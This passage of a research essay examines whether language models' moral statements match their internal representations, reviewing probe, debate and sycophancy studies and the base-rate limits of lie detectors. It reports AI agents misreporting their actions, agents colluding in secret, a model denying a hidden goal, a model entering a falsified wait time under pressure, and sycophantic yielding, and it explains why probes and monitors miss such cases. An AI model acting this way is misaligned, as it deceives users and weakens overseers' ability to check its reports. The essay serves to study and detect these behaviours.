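Pradhan and colleagues come close to this design. They first made each model choose a side, six times per question, and treated its majority choice as its own position. They then asked it to argue for each side in a new conversation. Two judge models scored the support in each reply from −4 to 4, with positive scores for the side the model had chosen. If a speech for the model's own side scores 3.9 and a speech against it scores −3.8, then

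influence of the model's own position = (3.9 + (−3.8)) / 2 = 0.05

influence of the request = (3.9 − (−3.8)) / 2 = 3.85

Across all models and topics, the influence of the request averaged 3.87 and the influence of the model's own position was close to zero. When users instead said which way they leaned and asked for help thinking the question through, the models' own positions affected the replies, most strongly on the moral dilemmas.

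The researchers also trained linear probes on three open-weight models to predict whether a request agreed with the model's own position. They read activations at the end of the stance in the prompt and where the reply begins. The probes performed above chance for every model and type of request, and a probe trained on requests for advice also worked on requests for an argument. In the clearest case, Ministral 14B almost always took the side the user leaned toward on public policy, yet a probe identified the model's own side with 88% accuracy, against a baseline of 53%.

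This is the best evidence so far that a model's own position remains readable when the user assigns it the opposite one. However, if the models usually choose the side that people generally favour, the probe might be detecting which side that is. Pradhan and colleagues say that it may also partly track the Assistant persona. They read the activations before the model began its argument, whereas Lampinen and colleagues read them after several turns. Both results could be right if the model's own position is readable at the start and the reading then moves towards the assigned side.

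Pradhan and colleagues also used steering to test whether the model's own position affects its argument. In requests for help thinking a question through, steering against the model's own side moved Qwen3.8-27B's average score from 1.29 to −1.76. When the model had to argue against its own side, the same steering barely changed its speeches. Pradhan and colleagues conclude that the model computes its position but doesn't use it when writing an assigned argument. That conclusion is too strong, because the steering pushed the model towards a side it was already supporting at nearly full strength. Steering it away from the assigned side would be a better test, since the speech would then have room to weaken.

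### Debaters with and against their prior stance

A model could still argue better or worse for an assigned side than for one it agrees with. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) studied this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* using debate, a method for supervising AI systems in which two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Earlier experiments treated any argument for a wrong answer as a lie, but a debater may believe the wrong answer, so Carro and colleagues measured the debaters' positions first.

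The researchers put 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, to GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model answered each question five times, and its most common answer was taken as its prior stance. They then paraphrased the questions and dropped any that at least one model answered inconsistently, which left 145. The prompt ruled out neutral answers, so a model may have been given a stance on some questions where it would normally decline to take a side.

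In one format, the debaters took turns. One model chose a side after reading a description of a judge whose views conflicted with the model's prior stance, and its opponent had to argue the other side. Models often switched to the side the judge seemed likely to prefer, but rarely switched without the description, so even a side the model picks for itself may not reflect its position. In the other format, the debaters spoke simultaneously, and every model argued both sides of every question against each of the others. Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the debates and was instructed to be objective.

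All four models were more persuasive when they argued for their prior stance, as measured by Elo ratings, which estimate strength from wins and losses. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments by the same model on the same question, it tended to rate those against the model's prior stance as clearer, more relevant and better supported. Those arguments also attacked the opponent somewhat more.

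The difference in persuasiveness may come from the judge, Haiku. It favoured the same side of a question in about 85% of its verdicts on the simultaneous debates, regardless of which model argued for that side. One of the study's dilemmas is whether a courtroom judge should take a large bribe to let a defendant go. All four debaters and Haiku presumably favour refusing, so the debater arguing for its prior stance would usually win even if both speeches were equally good. Having every model argue both sides makes the comparison between models fair, but it doesn't remove this problem. A better test would use questions on which the debaters disagree, and compare speeches for the same side by a model that favours it and a model that doesn't.

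GPT-5's ratings went the other way, so agreement with the popular side can't easily explain them. A model arguing for an unpopular side may have to answer more objections, or the training data may contain more good arguments for one side than the other. Either would affect the speech even if the model retained no stance while writing it. The study therefore gives some behavioural evidence that a model's prior stance is related to how it argues, but it doesn't show whether the activations during a speech contain that stance.

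### Assigned, yielding or persuaded

Suppose three conversations end with the model writing, "The death penalty is justified for the worst murders." In one, the user assigned it that side. In another, the user kept insisting until the model gave in. In the third, the user presented new evidence and the model revised its judgment. An assignment is usually visible in the prompt, but real users often insist and argue at the same time, so it is hard to tell whether the model yielded or was persuaded.

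Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, compared how 13 models responded to a user who agreed with a claim, one who disagreed and one who was undecided, across 38 topics including the death penalty. When the user asked for the model's opinion over five turns, the median model sided with whichever user it was talking to on 50% of topics. When the user argued without asking for an opinion, the figure rose to 79%. Kimi K2 was one of the few models that kept its position on the death penalty under argument.

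Nogueira and colleagues call this mirroring sycophancy, but the two users also present opposite arguments, so a model that was too easily persuaded by whatever it had just read would produce the same pattern. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), a study of debates between several models, offers a way to separate sycophancy from persuasion. In one condition, a model sees only the other models' answers, and in another it also sees their reasoning. If a model switches after seeing only the answers, no argument can have persuaded it.

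Yielding may not be a pretence, however. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave four recent models factual questions along with a user's wrong answer. They told the model either that the user would see its reply or that only a private grader would. The wrong answer influenced the models about equally in both cases, which suggests that yielding was not just an attempt to please the user. In two smaller models, removing 1,000 weights that supported yielding to users also made the models less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources. Yielding and persuasion may therefore share some mechanisms, and a probe might not clearly separate them. But Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that these mechanisms also underlie excessive validation of users' moral views, so the result may not apply to the death penalty.

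Other work suggests that a model can sometimes keep its original position after it yields. *Silent Dissent* (2026) studies models that abandon a correct answer to join a majority, and reports that some still represent the premise behind their original answer. It describes this as a represented premise rather than a belief. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026) gives a similar behavioural example, selected for its clarity, in which a model publicly endorsed a climate bill for five turns but rejected it off the record each time. The off-the-record answers were also responses to prompts, so they may be performances too.

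A model can also give in to the user while arguing an assigned side. In *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) used debates in which a model had to defend a position while the user repeatedly disagreed. Using activations from the first 5–10% of a reply, they could predict better than chance whether the model would switch to the user's side. They label every switch as sycophantic, but if the user's side was the model's default stance, the switch could equally be a return to its own view. Labels should therefore account for the model's default stance as well as its assigned side.

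### A model that opposes capital punishment

No study has followed a model's moral judgment from before it is assigned a side, through the argument, to the end of the role. Suppose an experimenter tries this with a model that says in nine of ten samples that it is wrong to execute a man convicted of three murders. The experimenter uses an evaluative probe trained on other acts and on speeches for both sides, scaled so that acts the model condemns by default average −1 and acts it approves of average 1.

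At each stage, the experimenter makes a copy of the conversation, adds "The state executes a man convicted of three murders", reads the probe at the full stop and discards the copy. The sentence contains no verdict, so agreement with a verdict can't determine the score. Discarding the copy prevents the added sentence from influencing the rest of the conversation. The readings are:

1. Before the assignment, after an unrelated exchange of similar length.
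2. After the user assigns the side for capital punishment, but before the model starts its speech.
3. After each paragraph of the speech.
4. After the user writes, "The debate is over, and you no longer have a side." The experimenter then asks for the model's own view and samples 20 answers.

The table shows four possible patterns, with invented numbers.

| Before | During the speech | After release | Model's own view after release | Likely meaning |
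|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | −0.7 | −0.8 | Wrong | The default judgment stays readable while the model argues against it |
| −0.8 | 0.6 | −0.7 | Wrong | The reading follows the assigned side and returns when the role ends |
| −0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | Not wrong | The model has changed its judgment, or the speech is still influencing it |
| −0.8 | −0.7 | −0.7 | Not wrong | The model is still performing or is yielding, or the probe has missed a change |

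If the reading barely moves, the experimenter should check that the probe can respond to a relevant change at all, because a probe that only recognises the topic of execution would also give a constant reading throughout the debate. One check is whether its score for reading a partner's messages rises when the partner has given permission. If the reading reverses and then returns, the reading taken before the speech helps to explain why. If it is still −0.8, the assignment alone didn't change the reading, but something about producing the argument did.

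A lasting change is harder to interpret because the role may still affect the model's answers after it is told to drop it. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, then asked it to set the essay aside and give its true perceptions. Compared with a control group, it rated Putin about one standard deviation higher after a favourable essay and about one lower after a critical essay. The positive or negative text in the conversation could explain much of this. But the effect was larger when the prompt said that GPT-4o could freely choose which essay to write, and differences in essay quality didn't account for that. Lehr and colleagues interpret this as something like a human need for consistency. A supposedly chosen essay may instead influence later answers more because it looks more like the model's own opinion.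 For this test, the experimenter should therefore assign the side outright.

To test whether writing the speech caused the lasting change, the experimenter can paste the same speech into a new conversation as someone else's work. If the reading moves just as far, the model didn't need to argue the side itself. The experimenter can then replace the speech with the user's bare statement that capital punishment is justified. A similar change would suggest that the model is yielding to the user, who has given no argument. If the change occurs only with the arguments, even when the user says they're wrong, persuasion is more likely. Even a real change would last only for that conversation, because the model's weights stay the same.

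When the model writes that execution is not wrong but the probe reading stays at −0.7, the experimenter can ask it in the same conversation to advise a governor on a prisoner's plea for clemency. If it recommends clemency because the state should not kill, its stated change of view has not carried over to its advice. If it recommends execution, the probe may have missed a real change, or the model may still be arguing the assigned side.

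## Interpreting a mismatch between statement and probe

In the capital punishment experiment, the researcher knows which side the model was given and can read the probe before and after the speech. An observer monitoring a model in ordinary use usually starts with one reply and one probe score. Suppose a user tells an employer about a rival job offer that doesn't exist, is pleased with the result, and asks the model whether this was wrong. The model says it wasn't, but an evaluative probe gives the act a clearly unfavourable score. The observer wants to know whether the model gave the user a verdict it doesn't hold.

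### Four questions in order

1. Did the model make the claim in its own voice?
2. Does it have a stable default stance on this act in this situation?
3. Has anyone validated the probe on moral claims in this kind of context?
4. Does the model's other behaviour agree with the statement or with the probe?

This order puts the easier checks first. You can usually tell from the transcript whether the model was playing a role, while validating a probe takes a labelled dataset. The order also prevents wasted work, because a behavioural test of a role-played claim may only measure how well the model stays in the role.

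If the system prompt made the model a ruthless negotiation coach, the claim is performative and the mismatch isn't evidence of insincerity. The observer can still conclude that the advice may differ from what the default Assistant would have said, which matters to a user who can't see the prompt. If the observer can't see the prompt either, they can't tell whether the claim is sincere or performative and should leave the mismatch unclassified.

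Hollinsworth and colleagues give a useful criterion for the default stance, which they call neutral elicitation. It applies when a context contains a pressure that we would expect the model to yield to, given its training. The model counts as believing a statement if it affirms the statement with high probability after the smallest change that removes the pressure, provided the changed context contains no competing incentive. In the salary case, the likely pressure is the user's remark that they are pleased with the result. The experimenter would delete that remark, keep the other facts and sample the answer again. If the model now says "wrong" 19 times out of 20, it has a default stance that the original answer can contradict. If it splits 11 to 9, the observer can report that the model gives inconsistent advice about bluffing, but not that it misreported its view.

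Validating the probe means testing it against default stances on moral claims, in conversations like the flagged one. One good benchmark result isn't enough, since every earlier lie detector that von Klinski and colleagues tried failed at least one of their tests for confounders. Without this validation, a mismatch is only a reason to investigate, and any behavioural evidence has to be judged independently of the probe. A failed validation doesn't show that the model has no judgment to find, just as the inverted factual probes in *The Truth Was Never Gone* didn't show that truth was lost.

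The model's later behaviour may be consistent with its statement. For example, it might defend its answer when challenged, reason from it in later questions and advise other applicants to bluff. The observer should then conclude that the probe is probably wrong, or that the model changed its judgment during the conversation. If the model instead advises other applicants against the same bluff, and the first three answers were also yes, the evidence supports calling the original claim insincere. It doesn't establish an intention to deceive, because post-training could have produced a habit of agreeing with pleased users.

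### Why most flags are not insincere claims

There is also a numerical reason to ask the first question first. As a hypothetical example, suppose a detector looks for mismatches in 10,000 moral statements, of which 8,000 are sincere, 1,900 are performative and 100 are insincere. Suppose also that it flags 2% of the sincere statements, 70% of the performative statements and 80% of the insincere statements.

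| | Statements | Flags | Flags left after a filter for mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | 8,000 | 160 | 144 |
| Performative | 1,900 | 1,330 | 67 |
| Insincere | 100 | 80 | 72 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,570 | 283 |

Only 80 of the 1,570 flags (5%) are insincere claims. Another 85% are performances, so the observer adds a filter for the mode of speaking. The filter removes 95% of the performative flags but wrongly removes 10% of the others. Of the 283 flags that remain, 72 (about 25%) are insincere claims.

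The share stays low because sincere claims outnumber insincere ones by 80 to 1. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, the detector flags 160 of the 8,000 sincere claims, twice the number of insincere claims it catches. Even a filter that removed every performance and nothing else would leave 80 insincere claims among 240 flags, or 33%. To raise the share to half, the detector would also have to cut its false-alarm rate on sincere claims to 1% without catching fewer insincere ones.

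The filter is still worth having because it would reduce the number of flags a reviewer reads for each insincere claim from about twenty to about four. However, the detector and filter together now miss 28 of the 100 insincere claims.

The result also depends heavily on how common insincerity is. If 1,000 of the statements were insincere and 7,100 sincere, 79% of the statements flagged by the same detector and filter would be insincere. Nobody knows the real rate for moral claims, and it presumably varies between models and kinds of conversation. An observer who knows only the detector's error rates therefore can't work out how much to trust a flag.

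### High AUROC, few detections

Lowering the false-alarm rate usually means catching fewer insincere claims, and a detector with a high AUROC can still catch few or none. This is because AUROC averages over all the sincere claims, while a strict threshold depends on the few that score as most suspicious. Suppose that, out of 1,000 sincere claims, 20 score as more suspicious than all 10 insincere claims in the sample and the other 980 score as less suspicious. The AUROC is 0.98, because an insincere claim outranks a sincere one in 98% of pairs. But a 1% limit on false alarms allows the detector to flag only ten sincere claims, so the threshold falls among the top 20 and the detector catches no insincere claims.

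*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case close to this. In its benchmark, AI agents carry out everyday tasks, such as returning an online order, under pressures that might lead them to misreport what they did. Another model compares each agent's report with the record of its actions. The researchers then ran the transcripts through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained linear probes on its activations. On transcripts from Gemini agents, the probe for explicit false claims reached an AUROC of 0.979. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught only 18.9% of the transcripts that contained such claims, but it caught 56.8% at 2% and all of them at 5%. A combined detector that also covered concealment and evasive wording had an AUROC of 0.943 and caught 17.9%, 35.9% and 74.4% at the same three rates.

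These rates are rough because only 37 transcripts contained explicit false claims. The probe caught seven of them at the strictest threshold. The rates also overstate the probe's performance, because Zhang and colleagues count detections per transcript but false alarms per turn, and each turn is another chance for a false alarm. With 16 turns, the benchmark's average, a rate of 1% per turn would trigger at least one alarm in about 15% of honest transcripts if the turns were independent.

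For example, assuming a perfect filter has removed every performance, we can apply the probe's rates to the remaining 8,000 sincere and 100 insincere moral claims.

| False-alarm rate | Sincere claims flagged | Insincere claims flagged | Insincere share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 19 | 19% |
| 2% | 160 | 57 | 26% |
| 5% | 400 | 100 | 20% |

Tightening the threshold from 2% to 1% raises the share of flags that are false, because it reduces correct flags by a larger proportion than false ones. Even with an AUROC of 0.979, about three-quarters or more of the flags are false at each of these thresholds.

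*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) reports a similar problem with probes for secret cooperation between AI agents. At a 1% false alarm rate, the best method caught 38% of cases on one test set, although another method caught every case on a different one. The paper suggests accumulating evidence over several interactions instead of relying on one reading. For a moral claim, the observer could recreate the conversation 20 times and count the flags. This would reduce random error, but a probe that misclassifies talk of salaries would probably do so all 20 times.

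### Innocent explanations

Even when the model speaks in its own voice, a mismatch may be unrelated to insincerity. One common reason is that the probed sentence describes the act differently than the user did. For example, the observer might score the sentence "An applicant tells an employer about a job offer that does not exist", while the user told the story in the first person and asked for a verdict on their own conduct.

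Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, measured how much such differences matter. They took 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and rewrote them without changing the central conflict. Four models judged each version. Small edits, such as changing a location, flipped 7.5% of the verdicts, which is within the 4% to 13% rate at which the models disagreed with themselves on unchanged dilemmas. Retelling the story from a different point of view flipped 24.3%.

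A user's stated opinion can also move a model's verdict away from that opinion. In one dilemma, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which makes her anxious. When he wrote "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of asking whether he was at fault, three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him. An experimenter who removes the user's opinion to find the model's default stance shouldn't assume that the opinion had made the model more lenient.

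The format of the question had at least as much effect as the point of view. Moving the same instructions into the system prompt changed 22.5% of the verdicts, and asking for the explanation first changed 22.8%. When the models received the dilemma with no instructions, 55% of the verdicts differed from those in the standard format. The models then often gave no verdict, and the share of replies that blamed the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. The 55% is less certain than the other figures because another model had to infer the verdicts from free text, and human annotators often disagreed about the exact category. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the task format brings out the "moral judge" in these models, and that judging isn't a stable default.

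Investigators should therefore measure the model's default stance in the same format as the flagged reply. If they measure it with a forced choice but the user asked for advice, many apparent contradictions will come from the difference in format. The four models, which include GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may be more consistent. However, four reasoning models in the same study changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the format changed.

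A change in the facts may justify a different verdict. If the employer had lied about its budget, the model might sincerely think this particular bluff acceptable while the probe's score for bluffing in general stayed unfavourable. Sauter and Schirmer found that adding details to a scenario made most models more willing to break a moral rule. Models that kept firmly to the rules in the plain scenarios shifted about as much on average as the others, so a firm default stance on bluffing doesn't guarantee the same stance once the user adds such details. In a small survey, human answers also shifted, by about 12 points, when strangers in the scenario were replaced with people close to the decision-maker.

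A shift of this size changes the majority verdict only if the model was already close to the middle, as in a move from 45% to 55% rather than from 5% to 15%. This fits van Nuenen and Sachdeva's finding that flips were concentrated where a model gave varied answers to the original dilemma. They measured variety by entropy, which is 0 when every answer is the same and about 0.4 when 15 answers split 10 to 5 between two verdicts. The predicted chance of a flip was 35% to 55% at an entropy of 0.4, depending on the model, compared with 15% to 25% at 0.05.

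Real uncertainty can also produce mismatches without any change in wording. Suppose a model answers "bluffing is wrong" in 60% of samples and "bluffing is not wrong" in the other 40%, while the probe always indicates the majority verdict. Then 40% of the answers will mismatch even though nothing is being concealed. Such uncertainty seems to be common in small models. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, asked OLMo-3-7B-Instruct which option a person in a dilemma should choose. Paraphrasing the dilemma changed the answer in 30% of scenarios, and in 20% it changed whether the answer broke the norm at stake. The observer should therefore score several paraphrases of the act and look at the spread. If the scores range from −0.6 to 0.4, a single reading of −0.3 is weak evidence of disapproval.

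Persona drift could also explain the mismatch if the question came after an hour of complaints about the employer. Asking again in a new conversation, with the same facts but without the complaints, would show whether the verdict depended on the earlier exchange.

The probe may also be measuring approval of the act rather than assent to the sentence. A model that sincerely says "Bluffing about a job offer is wrong" agrees with the sentence but disapproves of bluffing, so such a probe would give it a low score. An observer who interprets that score as disagreement with the sentence will wrongly flag the statement as insincere.

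A probe that mixes the two is harder to correct. Suppose it adds 1 for approval or −1 for disapproval, and then 1 for assent or −1 for dissent. Four claims would score as follows:

| Claim | Approval | Assent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Returning a lost wallet is right", said sincerely | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| "Returning a lost wallet is wrong", said insincerely | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| "Bluffing about a job offer is wrong", said sincerely | −1 | 1 | 0 |
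| "Bluffing about a job offer is fine", said insincerely | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Both condemnations score 0, so no threshold can separate the sincere one from the insincere one. Real probes may well have this problem, since both the preference vector from *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* and Lu, Song and Wang's Valence-Assent Axis mix evaluation with truth or agreement. Scoring each act with both "is right" and "is wrong" would show this mixing.

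### When actions don't follow judgments

Behavioural checks are also hard to interpret, because models often fail to act on values they state, even when nobody suspects a lie. In *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) gave models survey questions about values and then asked them to rate actions in related situations. ("Probing" in the title refers to these questionnaires, not to activations.) For example, they compared how important a model said family was with how it rated taking elderly parents into one's home. The correlations were mostly between 0.1 and 0.3. Even at 0.3, the stated value accounts for only 9% of the variation in the ratings. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) also reports weak alignment between the values models declare and those they express in decisions.

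These comparisons are loose, because a model can value family highly and still think a care home is the better choice. The models Shen and colleagues tested were also mostly small and are now old. The results are still a good reason not to test the salary claim against the model's general statements about honesty. The test should use the same act, for instance by asking the model to draft the email that mentions the invented offer.

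Reblitz-Richardson made this closer comparison using two versions of each of 248 scenarios, one asking what a person should do and the other putting the model in that person's place. In one scenario, Dana has to enter the average wait for emergency patients at the hospital where she works. The true figure is 38 minutes, but a bonus that pays for three jobs, including Dana's, requires a figure below 30. OLMo-3 consistently answered that Dana should enter the true figure, but when acting as Dana, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs.

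The study then focused on scenarios where the model's actions varied or clearly contradicted its judgment. In 19% of these, the model usually broke the norm after judging a different option right. The rate was 10% when the experimenter removed the pressure, for instance by deleting the bonus and the threat to Dana's job. The difference between these rates is barely distinguishable from zero, but the increase under pressure is clearer on a finer measure based on the model's output probabilities.

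OLMo-3's judgment about Dana may have been sincere even though the model acted against it. A behavioural check on the salary claim should therefore use situations where neither answer benefits the model. It should also allow the same amount of reasoning before the judgment and the action. OLMo-3 reasoned before judging but had to act immediately, with a single letter, which probably explains part of the 10%.

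More reasoning doesn't reliably close the gap. In the two models in the study that showed the gap, OLMo-3 and Llama 3.1 8B, it moved actions back towards the models' own judgments. But *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) found across 4,941 scenarios that models often wrote dialogue that departed from their stated values, even after explicit reasoning. The two studies measure different things, since one uses a fixed menu of actions and the other uses free dialogue.

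An observer has to measure how often each model's actions depart from its judgments, because rates from one model can't be carried over to another. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct showed the gap, while Tulu 3, which another organisation trained from the same base model, showed none that the study could detect.

### When statement and probe agree

Agreement between a model's statement and a probe doesn't show that the model has good values. Suppose a model says that it is fine to sell elderly customers insurance they don't need, and the probe's score for the act is also favourable. The two agree because the model sincerely holds a bad view. A lie detector only compares what a model says with what it represents internally, so it can't show whether the view is morally right.

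The detector flags 2% of sincere claims, whatever they endorse, so if 50 of the 8,000 in the earlier calculation endorsed something seriously wrong, it would flag about one of them. Training can produce such views. Sturgeon and colleagues found that after emergent misalignment training, praise of dictators scored closer to true on the model's truth probe, so finding no mismatch with that probe would not have been reassuring.

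A probe that follows the active persona makes the error easier to commit. In the calculation, the detector flagged 70% of performances because its probe tracked the model's default judgment while the model said something else. If the probe followed each character instead, the detector might flag only 2% of performances, the same rate as for sincere claims. The total would fall to 278 flags, of which 80, or 29%, would be insincere. This looks better than the 25% reached with the filter, and it requires no filter. But the probe's reading would now match whatever the persona said. When Gemma played a sadist, its preference probe scored harmful replies above harmless ones, so the sadist's praise of cruelty would have matched the reading. If a model adopted such a character unprompted, this detector would probably not flag it.

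Agreement between statement and probe also applies only to the persona that was active during the test. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe rarely flagged their cloud-promoting model when it denied its hidden goal to free users. The researchers suggest that the persona talking to free users might be said to "believe" the denial. They warn that probing a model while a harmful persona is inactive may not detect any risk.

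Consistency between judgment, reasoning and action also doesn't guarantee good conduct. Reblitz-Richardson wrote scenarios in which following a written approval rule would harm someone who wasn't present. Reasoning about the stakes still moved OLMo-3 and GPT-OSS-20B towards following the rule and away from protecting that person.

Evaluating a model's values therefore requires a standard from outside the model, such as a developer's list of acts the model should condemn. The experimenter can compare the model's verdicts, advice and choices with that list, under several personas and for different kinds of user. The model that sincerely approves of selling needless insurance would fail this comparison on its first answer, so the experimenter would not need a probe to detect the problem.
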